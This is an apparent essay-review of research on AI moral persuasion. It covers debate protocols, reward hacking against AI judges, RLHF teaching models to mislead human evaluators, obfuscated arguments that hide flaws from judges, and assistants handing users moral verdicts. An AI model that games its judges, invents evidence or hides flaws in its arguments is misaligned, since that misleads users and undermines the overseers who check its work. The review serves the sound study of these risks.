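Teng and colleagues chose acts that people rated near the middle of the scale, with only moderate confidence, so that ratings could move in either direction. A student can think a little better of a manager who favours his relatives without changing anything else in their life. But if Alice decides that animals matter as much as people do, she may have to change what she eats and how she uses her money, and she may annoy some of her friends. Barnes similarly distinguished beliefs that guide people's actions from beliefs that they mainly profess, and thought the professed beliefs were easier to change but mattered less.

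On the other hand, people's views are still unsettled on the moral questions they leave open. Experiments on weakly held judgements may therefore be better evidence about the deferral period than about, say, converting a devout believer.

The lack of evidence over longer periods is a bigger gap. Most of these conversations lasted minutes, and the moral experiments followed people for only two weeks. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, AI models changed opinions on policy more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, only about 14% of the AI's effect remained. In a separate test with charitable giving, they detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

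Such fading would matter less if people kept coming back. Barnes pointed out that a persuader only has to win enough trust in one conversation that the person returns before the effect wears off. Suppose one conversation shifts Alice's view by one point, and the effect halves every four weeks. If she talks to the same AI every week and each talk works as well as the first, the total shift levels off at about six points, when each week's fading cancels out the new gain. Later talks may well do less than the first, but no experiment has yet measured how much less on a moral question.

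Barnes was more worried about this sort of long contact than about any single conversation. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than canvassers do. Campaigns can't provide everyone with that kind of relationship, but an AI companion or assistant could spend hours a week with each of millions of people. Researchers have begun to collect the data needed to study this. *Talk2AI* (2026) recorded people discussing the same topic with an AI once a week for four weeks, although the topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation.

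The models are also old by now. Lyu and colleagues registered their plans in October 2024, and today's systems are much more capable, so the results are better evidence of the least that AI persuaders can do than of the most.

None of these experiments had rival AI systems competing for the same person over months. In the moral experiments, each participant heard one chatbot argue one side of each case, and nobody argued the other side. Opposing persuaders might cancel each other out, or the advantage might go to whichever reached the person first or spent the most time with her. Three persuaders worked on Alice in the same year, and each of their AIs could adapt to what the others had already made her believe.

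## Why might misleading moral arguments be easier to produce than to refute?

If the AIs trying to persuade Alice of different views are equally capable, the outcome may depend on whether sound arguments have an advantage over unsound ones. People who trust open discussion usually assume they do, since an opponent can point out the flaw in an unsound argument. AI could weaken that advantage in four ways. Developers can more easily train a model to persuade people than to help them find the truth. A persuader can search through many arguments and send only the most appealing. Finding a flaw in a long argument may take far more work than planting one. And moral questions have no agreed answers to check a suspicious argument against.

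### Training AI to persuade

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described the training problem as the driver of the slower of two ways AI could end in catastrophe, the other being sudden. Someone who wants Bob to vote for a candidate can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether that candidate would bring about the society he wants can't learn this way, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap, since it lets people test huge numbers of strategies for any goal they can measure soon afterwards. He credited Dai with the clearest example, the difference between persuading someone and helping them figure out what's true.

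In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in maths, where they could check the answers. At Google DeepMind, they trained a language model on hard problems and rewarded it according to how often a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. They kept the correct answers out of the training. The model improved for a while, but then the judge kept accepting more of its answers while fewer of them were right, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. This is known as reward hacking.

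The researchers noticed this because maths problems have known correct answers. A company that trained a model on moral conversations and rewarded it when people came to agree with it would see agreement rise, but would have no such answers to check whether the model was right.

### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments on training AI to persuade concern politics. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. In one of the experiments, about two-fifths of the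 effect on agreement remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the average effect of the open-source models. One model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because each one's replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

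The researchers also gave the models different instructions. Telling them to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. That last result is mildly reassuring about moral persuasion, although the topics were policies rather than basic values.

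Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The researchers used an AI model to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. This combination made about 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate.

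The false claims probably weren't what changed people's minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it didn't become more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of asking a model for so many facts at once, so a careful persuader might remove the false claims without losing much persuasiveness.

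The listener has a lot to check. If Alice hears 22 claims and six or seven are false, she doesn't know which, so she has to check them all. At five minutes each, that takes nearly two hours. Her own AI could do it much faster, and factual claims at least have sources to look up. But even if all 22 are true, she still has to find out what the persuader left out.

### Searching for the most appealing argument

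Choosing the best of 12 replies is a small search. The marketer carried out a much larger one to find an advertisement that would turn its viewer into a paperclip enthusiast. A simple model shows how much searching can increase persuasiveness, even if no doctrine is naturally easier to spread than another.

Suppose every argument has a score for how appealing it is. The scores of unsound arguments follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of sound arguments have the same spread but an average of 1, so a random sound argument is more appealing than a random unsound one about three times out of four. The table shows the average score of the best argument that each side finds.

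| Arguments searched | Best unsound argument | Best sound argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.85 |

An adviser who gives Alice a typical sound argument scores 1.00, while a persuader who gives her the best of 100 unsound arguments scores 2.51. If the adviser also picks the best of 100 sound arguments, the adviser scores 3.51. The persuader then has to search roughly 2,600 arguments to match that score, and with 10,000 he scores a higher 3.85. In this model, an advantage of one standard deviation can make up for searching about 26 times fewer arguments.

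So the side defending the truth wins if both sides search equally hard for persuasive arguments, but in ordinary life they often don't. A friend who explains why she stopped eating fish gives her own reasons and wouldn't think to test a hundred others first. An honest adviser that does search also chooses arguments for their appeal, so if it is wrong about which ones are sound, it will mislead Alice very effectively.

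The honest side also has to check that its arguments are sound, while the persuader does not. Suppose that checking makes each argument take ten times as much effort. With the effort the persuader puts into 100 arguments, the honest side can search only ten, and its lead shrinks to 2.54 against 2.51. The lead disappears if unsound arguments vary more in appeal, which seems plausible because the persuader can say anything. If their standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 1, the best of 100 unsound arguments scores 3.76, which is higher than the best of 100 sound ones.

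In the model, a persuader can measure appeal perfectly, but real persuaders have to guess. Hackenburg and colleagues gained a useful but modest 2.3 points by choosing among a dozen replies. Alice could also discount a message if her AI could tell that someone had picked it from thousands, though the sender has no reason to mention the ones he rejected.

### Hiding a flaw in a long argument

The search model leaves out replies from critics, who can usually answer a misleading argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using such replies to supervise AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal relies on the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If one AI presents a thousand-step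 argument with a mistake in it, the other can point out the mistake, and the judge only has to examine that step.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested this with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They fixed several dishonest tactics, such as evasiveness and ambiguity, by changing the rules. But they found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few fatal errors that neither side can locate. The honest debater can see that the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong.

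Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with a huge number whose prime factors nobody can find. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing first that it has no prime factor below a certain size and then that it has none above it. At least one of these steps must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors are, and finding that out is what makes the number hard to factor. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work on a judge, who could see that one side had set an impossible task. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

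A debater can follow their recipe for building such an argument without knowing where the argument goes wrong. He starts with the answer he has to defend and picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. He argues for that claim, then repeats the process to support it. After many rounds, he is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

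Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks 50 at random has a 95% chance of missing it. She can't distrust every long argument either, because a correct one looks much the same. A dishonest critic can claim that a correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and an honest debater can't disprove this without going through every step.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a partial solution. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then has to pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden a flaw that neither side can find, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the claims, and the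 prover can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computation. A revised version from July 2026 corrects a mistake in the original theorem. But the method also rejects correct arguments when small changes in the probabilities of their steps would overturn the conclusion.

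Some important moral arguments are this sensitive to small changes. For example, one argument says Alice should care a great deal about insects because there are so many of them, even if each has only a 1% chance of feeling pain. If that chance is one percentage point lower, it is zero, and the argument fails. The method would probably reject this argument, which might protect Alice from a mistake or stop her from learning something important.

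The method also assumes that a person can settle the smallest questions correctly. That is reasonable when such a question is whether a train speeds up on a bend. In a moral debate, it may be whether a fish's pain matters as much as equal pain in a human, which could be what the two sides originally disagreed about.

Alice can more simply defend herself by rejecting an argument because its conclusion seems absurd to her, even if she can't find the flaw. People do this all the time, and often they are right. But a slaveholder could have dismissed the case for abolition in the same way.

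### Judging work that has no answer key

If Alice can't check an argument against a known answer, she needs someone with good judgement, and her AI is the obvious candidate. There is little direct evidence on how well AI judges moral arguments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar skill by asking models to judge AI safety research proposals, where even experts can't look up which proposal is better.

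The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before these discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept the comparisons in which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed clearly. For the 92 pairs of proposals that remained, they estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

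The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Almost all the others performed at about chance level, including some of the best models on general tests of practical work. An AI could therefore write many plausible proposals, while other AIs of similar or greater ability could barely tell which ones experts would prefer. If moral arguments are similar, a persuader's AI will have an easier job than Alice's AI.

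This is only indirect evidence. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on pairs that addressed different research questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and for moral questions it isn't clear who the experts are.

### When the truth has an advantage

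Recent debate experiments give more support to the idea that criticism favours the truth. Kenton and colleagues repeated their maths training with a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's own accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then held steady instead of falling.

But this worked only because the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic learned to write long criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right, because the judge gave too much weight to length. The researchers think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated points, and the people who write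 to Alice have no such limit.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. A critic clearly improved the verdicts in three of the five pairs of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible. Rebuttals added almost nothing, so a single good criticism may provide most of the benefit.

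Debate can help human judges too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited people so that about half started with a false belief on a scientific or technical question, such as whether supersonic aircraft had ever existed. One group read two AIs arguing for opposite answers to a related question, and the share who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong, and their accuracy didn't improve.

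The debates helped, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The most confident quarter or so of the judgements were right 75% of the time, so confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges who read AI debates about disputed factual claims did better, with 70.1% accuracy.

AI judges who discuss a debate among themselves sometimes give up right answers more often than wrong ones. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven judges, giving four one background belief and three the opposite. When all seven ran on the same model, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. Alice may therefore do better to consult several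 different AI systems than many copies of one.

All these questions had correct answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, which are closer to moral disagreements, and found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. If models tend to favour true positions, the truth would have an advantage even when the correct answer isn't known. But arguments against a model's own view tended to be rated higher for quality in side-by-side comparisons, and a persuader could train a model to favour whatever view he wants to spread.

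Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind and one of Kenton's co-authors, told Dai that having a ground truth probably helps people reason well but didn't seem tremendously important to him. He expects AI to be capable of the kind of philosophical reasoning people do. He has also pointed out that explicit reasoning works well in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved, so people should be able to notice when their quick reactions mislead them.

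Dai found Shah's view of AI plausible but didn't see how anyone could be confident enough in it to stop worrying. He thought that explicit reasoning probably has its own adversarial examples, meaning arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. He suggested that people already exploit this weakness in one another, as in cults and conspiracy theories. Shah agreed on balance that such arguments probably exist, but thought this was less clear than it is for machine learning.

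Shah is right that much of philosophy doesn't need an answer key. A critic can show that a moral argument contradicts itself or uses a word in two senses, as in maths. Premises are harder to check, since people often accept them because they seem right. In the Hong Kong experiment, five minutes with a chatbot changed how wrong an act seemed. If a persuader spends a month making the premises of an argument about fish seem obvious to Alice, and the argument is consistent, a critic may have no error to show her.

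## Can a person's own AI adviser mislead them without meaning to?

Alice's AI has learned to bring her the tidy arguments she enjoys. While trying to help her, it could make a premise about fish seem obvious to her without anyone planning it. The AI would still be intent-aligned, and looking for a hidden aim won't protect her because it has none.

### Learning what convinces people

Developers train most AI assistants partly on human approval. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the assistant learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. But raters can only reward answers that look right to them, and those answers may be wrong.

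In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a small model that answered questions about long passages. Human evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF training, they approved more of the model's answers, but hardly any more of the answers were right. In one version of the experiment, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

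Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone. A technique that had almost perfectly detected deliberately planted bad behaviour in another model did no better than chance on this one. The model was tiny by today's standards and three minutes is short, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current assistants. But Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2026 with an AI judge.

A company that wants its AI to get better at philosophy might have it write arguments and ask professional philosophers to grade them. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, points out that this trains the AI to write arguments that philosophers find persuasive, which aren't necessarily correct. He worries that even a friendly superintelligence could develop an extremely convincing but badly mistaken ethics and set humanity permanently on the wrong path. It would have little reason to doubt itself, since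 the best available critics would agree with it.

Philosophers might do better if they had months to attack each argument and could ask other AI systems for objections. But they would still be choosing among arguments that the AI had learned to make appealing to them.

Dickens had hoped that AI could write moral arguments as proofs, but that works only for some questions. He has since sketched a remedy that trains the AI on questions whose answers can be proved. People would rate the AI's answers as usual, but when they approved of an answer that was provably wrong, the AI would be penalized instead of rewarded. It should learn from this that fooling its raters brings no reward.

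This would help with ethics only if the lesson carried over to questions where nobody can prove anything, and the AI might learn only to avoid provable mistakes. Dickens thinks the method probably wouldn't work, because he doubts that this kind of training can prevent misalignment in general. He isn't sure whether it would lower the risk or raise it. His hunch is that there should be some way to make an AI that is good at being right and truly bad at persuading, rather than one that pretends to be bad at it for the reward.

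### Searching for what Alice would endorse

Better training would not remove the danger Dai described, in which a helpful AI takes its user outside the range where her judgement is reliable. Suppose Alice's AI looks for the argument she would most firmly endorse, and one argument in a thousand would convince her completely whatever its merits. The AI has about a 1% chance of finding at least one such argument if it considers ten, and about a 63% chance if it considers a thousand. If it finds one, it will choose it, because it judges arguments only by how firmly Alice would endorse them.

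A more diligent assistant is therefore more likely to mislead her. It could compensate by checking whether many unrelated arguments lead to the same conclusion. Christiano, Cotra and Xu are similarly suspicious of views that depend on one particular advertisement. Or it could choose arguments for their soundness, regardless of how much she would like them, but it would then rely on its own idea of sound moral reasoning, which could also be wrong.

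A mistaken adviser does less harm if the user examines its advice. Alice might reject a bad argument about fish, or at least ask for a better one. How much protection this gives depends on whether people weigh an AI's moral reasons or simply take its word.

### Taking the advice without the reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this in three studies with people in Britain, using everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online.

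In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

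In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot about problems of their own choosing. For half of them, the chatbot had instructions to give useless advice. It told one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. The chatbot then gave everyone competent advice about a dilemma, and the people who had just received useless advice changed their answers about as much as the others.

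In the third study, all 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group got sensible reasons for it, another got only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third got absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option. Adding sensible reasons did not work significantly better, and adding absurd ones moved people 6.9 points away from the selfish option.

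Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if nothing looks wrong, defer to it, though participants tended to report that the chatbot hadn't affected their answer. If the researchers are right, Alice's AI could give her excellent reasons and she might still adopt its view mainly because it was the AI's. She would then hold a conclusion about animals that she could not defend or correct by herself.

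The evidence for this is weaker than it first looks. The averages in the third study imply that sensible reasons moved people by about ten points, compared with seven for no reasons. That gap could easily be chance, but it could also reflect a modest benefit. The researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they didn't check whether any of the changes lasted. Most adults also already know the sensible reasons, such as that an extra $100 is useful. Reasons may matter more on questions where people have more to learn. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it more persuasive.

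Wolff's (2026) University of Regensburg dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, gives the deference explanation some support. Its four studies compared moral advice from AI and from humans and found them about equally influential, both in dilemmas about sacrificing a life and in everyday conflicts. Advice also led people to reverse decisions they had already made. Wolff thinks people use moral advice as a shortcut, whether it comes from AI or a human.

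One of the four studies suggests a partial defence. When a human and an AI gave the same advice, most people followed it. When the two disagreed, people decided based on the content of each piece of advice and how helpful it seemed. So Alice may think harder if she regularly hears from someone who disagrees with her AI, though she could still pick the adviser who sounds more helpful.

### Asking an AI for a moral verdict

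Outside experiments, people decide when to ask for moral advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for several kinds of "disempowerment potential". The one closest to moral reflection is value judgement distortion, where a user hands moral judgements over to the AI, so its values could replace their own.

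Severe cases appeared in about one conversation in 2,100, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. In many of them, Claude judged other people, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", dividing the blame for quarrels into percentages and telling users to end relationships. It seldom asked what the users thought about love or fair treatment. The users had nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?", and they rarely argued with the answer.

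People also tended to like these conversations. In a separate sample of chats that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings alone could end up encouraging disempowering answers. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a model of human preferences of the kind developers use in training, it neither strongly favoured such answers nor discouraged them.

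The study measured potential harm rather than actual harm, and a firm verdict may be what someone with a violent partner needs. In the main sample, the researchers found no user whose values had actually been distorted. That is only mildly reassuring, because they could detect distortion only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, which the marketer's paperclip enthusiast would never have done.

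Their definition of distortion also concerns whether a judgement is authentic, meaning true to the person's own values, which they say people have to discover for themselves. By that standard, an AI that talked a slaveholder out of a sincere belief in slavery might count as distorting his values, while one that helped him express the belief would not. A check on moral reflection needs a way to tell better changes in values from worse ones.

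### Moving people as a good discussion would

One way to do this without an answer key is to compare AI conversations with a process people already trust. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question opposing experts, then survey them again. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) took 65 policy proposals from four such polls and had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six leading AI models. Three-quarters discussed some of the proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

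The researchers set the models up as discussion partners and didn't tell them to persuade anyone. After about ten minutes, 44% of those who had discussed the proposals said the chat had changed their views. Support for a proposal tended to rise or fall in the AI chats as it had in the original polls. People who talked about travel showed no similar shift, so the discussions of the proposals seem to have caused it.

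This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary AI adviser can influence people roughly as an informed discussion would. It fits poorly with the idea that assistants mostly flatter or mislead their users.

The one clear difference was that the original polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the AI chats did not. Individual views also spread out slightly after the chats, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may tell people what they want to hear more often than a fellow citizen with opposing politics would. They didn't test this explanation, but it matches what Alice's AI did with her tidy arguments.

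The proposals covered topics such as voting systems, energy and taxes, and 34 of the 65 were about how chatbots should behave. A person can change her mind about many of these by learning how a policy works, without changing her values. An AI that explains ranked-choice voting well might still be a poor guide to whether a fish's pain matters as much as a person's. The comparison is also of average shifts across many people, and an average can move in a sensible direction while some individuals are badly misled.

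Researchers could run the same test on moral questions if someone first held deliberative polls about them, but the polls would be a less reliable standard there. Two hundred years ago, a careful discussion among citizens might well have endorsed views that nearly everyone now rejects, and an AI that moved people away from those views would have failed the test. Hewitt and colleagues accept that an AI's influence may sometimes be better than a poll's, and recommend investigating large differences between the two case by case.

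All six models shifted people's views in much the same way, even though users found some far more compelling than others. The models may all have been conveying the same good information, but if they share a moral blind spot, Alice won't discover it by asking each of them.

### Which version of Alice should the AI help?

An adviser could try to avoid imposing its own ethics by working from Alice's. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers a personalised adviser that keeps two pictures of its user, one of who she is now and one of who she wants to become. It gives the advice most likely to bring her closer to the person she wants to be.

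Lang gives the example of a lapsed vegetarian who hopes to give up meat again. A generous host offers her a meat dish, and she asks her AI whether to eat it. The AI reminds her of her aim, and she replies that she doesn't hold those values. The AI may have misunderstood her from the start, or she may have sincerely changed her mind. She may also still believe what she did before and be making excuses because the food smells good.

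An AI adviser that "drops anchor" holds a person to the values she started with, which may stop her from growing. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says she now values, so it goes along with every excuse and passing mood. Carroll and colleagues modelled much the same choice mathematically and found flaws in both options.

Lang's answer is an approach he calls co-reasoning. When a person's values seem to change, the AI asks her what changed and why, points out conflicts between what she says and what she does, and explains its own doubts. The more sudden, important and poorly explained the change, the more explanation it expects before it revises its picture of her. She has to show only that her values have changed, not that the new ones are right. The AI can't overrule her, and it waits if the evidence is unclear.

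This would give Alice some protection against a persuader who tries to change her values quickly. It could also slow down a good change that she can't yet explain. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong. If an AI had asked Huck to explain himself, he would have given a much better argument for turning Jim in than for helping him.

An adviser's questions can also shape the user's answers. Lang recognises that people may trust a machine's account of who they want to be, and that the account may then come true. He suggests that advisers should by default stick to plainly stated facts, and he thinks the risk is much like the influence friends and advertisers already have. His view seems too relaxed if people defer to moral advice as readily as Landes and colleagues believe, because a user who accepts whatever sounds good enough contributes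 little to co-reasoning.

Slow changes are harder to catch. Lang's adviser asks for the most explanation when a change is abrupt, so if Alice's views shift a little each week, it may not ask about the shift in any one conversation. Her AI would have to compare her views with those she held a year ago, and tell her how many of the arguments she had read since then were ones it chose because she would like them.

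## What happens when rival parties all use AI to persuade?

However well Alice's AI keeps track of her changing views, other people will keep trying to change them. The poultry company, the animal-rights group and Bob all use AI to reach her, and each one's efforts give the others a reason to do more. One hope is that these efforts will cancel out and leave Alice about where careful thought would have taken her. Experiments in which people heard AIs argue both sides give this hope some support, though only on questions of fact. The competition itself also does harm, because it rewards haste and gives people reason to distrust anyone who argues with them.

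### How one side's persuasion draws in the other

Suppose the animal-rights group uses an AI to talk to undecided people, while the poultry company still relies on human staff. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than even human experts, so the staff are probably at a disadvantage. The company's managers may dislike persuasive AI and wish neither side had it, but they keep losing support until they use it too. This can happen even if both sides are honest and each sincerely thinks it is correcting the other's distortions.

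Rivals don't always match each other, though. In the 2026 US midterm elections, the money for AI-made ads came mostly from one side. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. According to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026), Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos, betting that voters' worries about fake content would make the technology a liability.

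So a side can risk holding back if it expects the public to punish the other side's methods. But the public can only punish methods it sees. Anyone can watch a campaign video, while only Alice sees the books that a friendly correspondent recommends to her.

### What the race costs

Economists have a simple model for contests of this kind. Two sides compete for a prize worth 100 to each. Each side chooses how much effort to spend, measured in the same units as the prize, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one side spends *x* and the other *y*, the first side's expected net gain is 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

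Suppose Bob and his opponent in the land dispute each spend 1 to win Alice's support. Their chances are even, and each has an expected net gain of 49. But if Bob stays at 1, his opponent does best by spending 9, which gives him a 90% chance of winning and an expected net gain of 81. Bob's best reply to 9 is 21, and his opponent's best reply to 21 is almost 25. Once both spend 25, neither can do better by spending more or less. Their chances are even again, but each now has an expected net gain of only 25, because together they spend half the value of the prize.

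The effort may not all be wasted, since Alice may learn something from two people who work hard to convince her. But the loss could also be larger. If each side's chance of winning depended on the square of its effort, a small lead would count for more, so each side would spend 50 and nothing would be left.

Some messages may also be easier to promote than others, as Christiano suspected of some values. The next table shows the result when each unit of effort behind the easier message counts as much as several units behind the other.

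| Advantage of the easier message | Each side spends | Total spent | Easier message wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50% |
| Twice as easy | 22.2 | 44.4 | 67% |
| Four times as easy | 16.0 | 32.0 | 80% |
| Ten times as easy | 8.3 | 16.5 | 91% |

A message that is twice as easy to sell wins two times in three, whatever its merits. That is good news if sound arguments are easier to sell, and equally bad news if simple doctrines are. Both sides spend the same amount in every row, so the losing side doesn't lose because it spent less.

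The two sides also put less effort into persuasion as the contest becomes more uneven, because the weaker side is less likely to win, which gives both sides less reason to try. A drop in persuasion could therefore mean either that people have become harder to persuade or that one side has nearly won.

In this model, if AI improves equally for both sides, their shares and spending stay the same, even if their effort becomes ten times as effective. A side gains only if its AI is better than the other side's. A small lead may grow, because the side that talks to more people has more conversations to train its AI on.

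### Handing over to AI that nobody fully trusts

Suppose Bob and his opponent are each putting in 25 units of effort when a new AI appears that would double the effect of each unit. Neither fully trusts it. Whoever uses it has a one-in-ten chance of suffering damage worth 100 units, which is an average loss of 10.

If Bob alone adopts the AI, he can expect about 34 after allowing for the risk, while his opponent can expect 11. If both adopt it, their advantages cancel and each can expect 15. If neither does, each can expect 25. Bob therefore does better by adopting the AI whatever his opponent does, and the same is true for his opponent. So both take the risk and end up worse off than they were before the AI appeared.

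When rival parties all use AI to persuade, people who would rather think slowly could end up relying on AI they have no good reason to trust, as Christiano warned.

Fear of the damage could still hold both sides back, since with these numbers neither would adopt an AI whose expected damage was above about 19. But they have to estimate the damage themselves during the race, and an untrustworthy AI may look safer than it is. Some of the harm would probably also fall on other people, including Alice, and neither side has a reason to count that.

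### Do opposing persuaders cancel out?

Hearing both sides might lead people to the right answer, or the opposing arguments might cancel out and leave everyone with the view they started with. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports data that can distinguish these outcomes. The researchers recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them whether factual claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question either of them. In another 448 sessions, a single copy argued for an answer that might be right or wrong.

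Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two AIs but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. A lone AI adviser succeeded 75% of the time when it argued for the truth to someone who was initially wrong, and 51% of the time when it argued for a falsehood to someone who was initially right.

The researchers also recorded how often people changed their answers, according to how confident they had been at the start.

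| Confidence at the start | Gave up a right answer, one AI | Gave up a right answer, two AIs | Gave up a wrong answer, one AI | Gave up a wrong answer, two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40.7% | 11.8% | 53.6% | 61.5% |
| Moderate | 35.6% | 20.2% | 46.5% | 50.0% |
| High | 26.7% | 13.1% | 41.9% | 33.3% |

When a second AI argued the other side, people gave up right answers much less often, while the differences in how often they gave up wrong answers were small enough to be chance. If the opposing AIs had merely blocked each other, both kinds of change should have become rarer.

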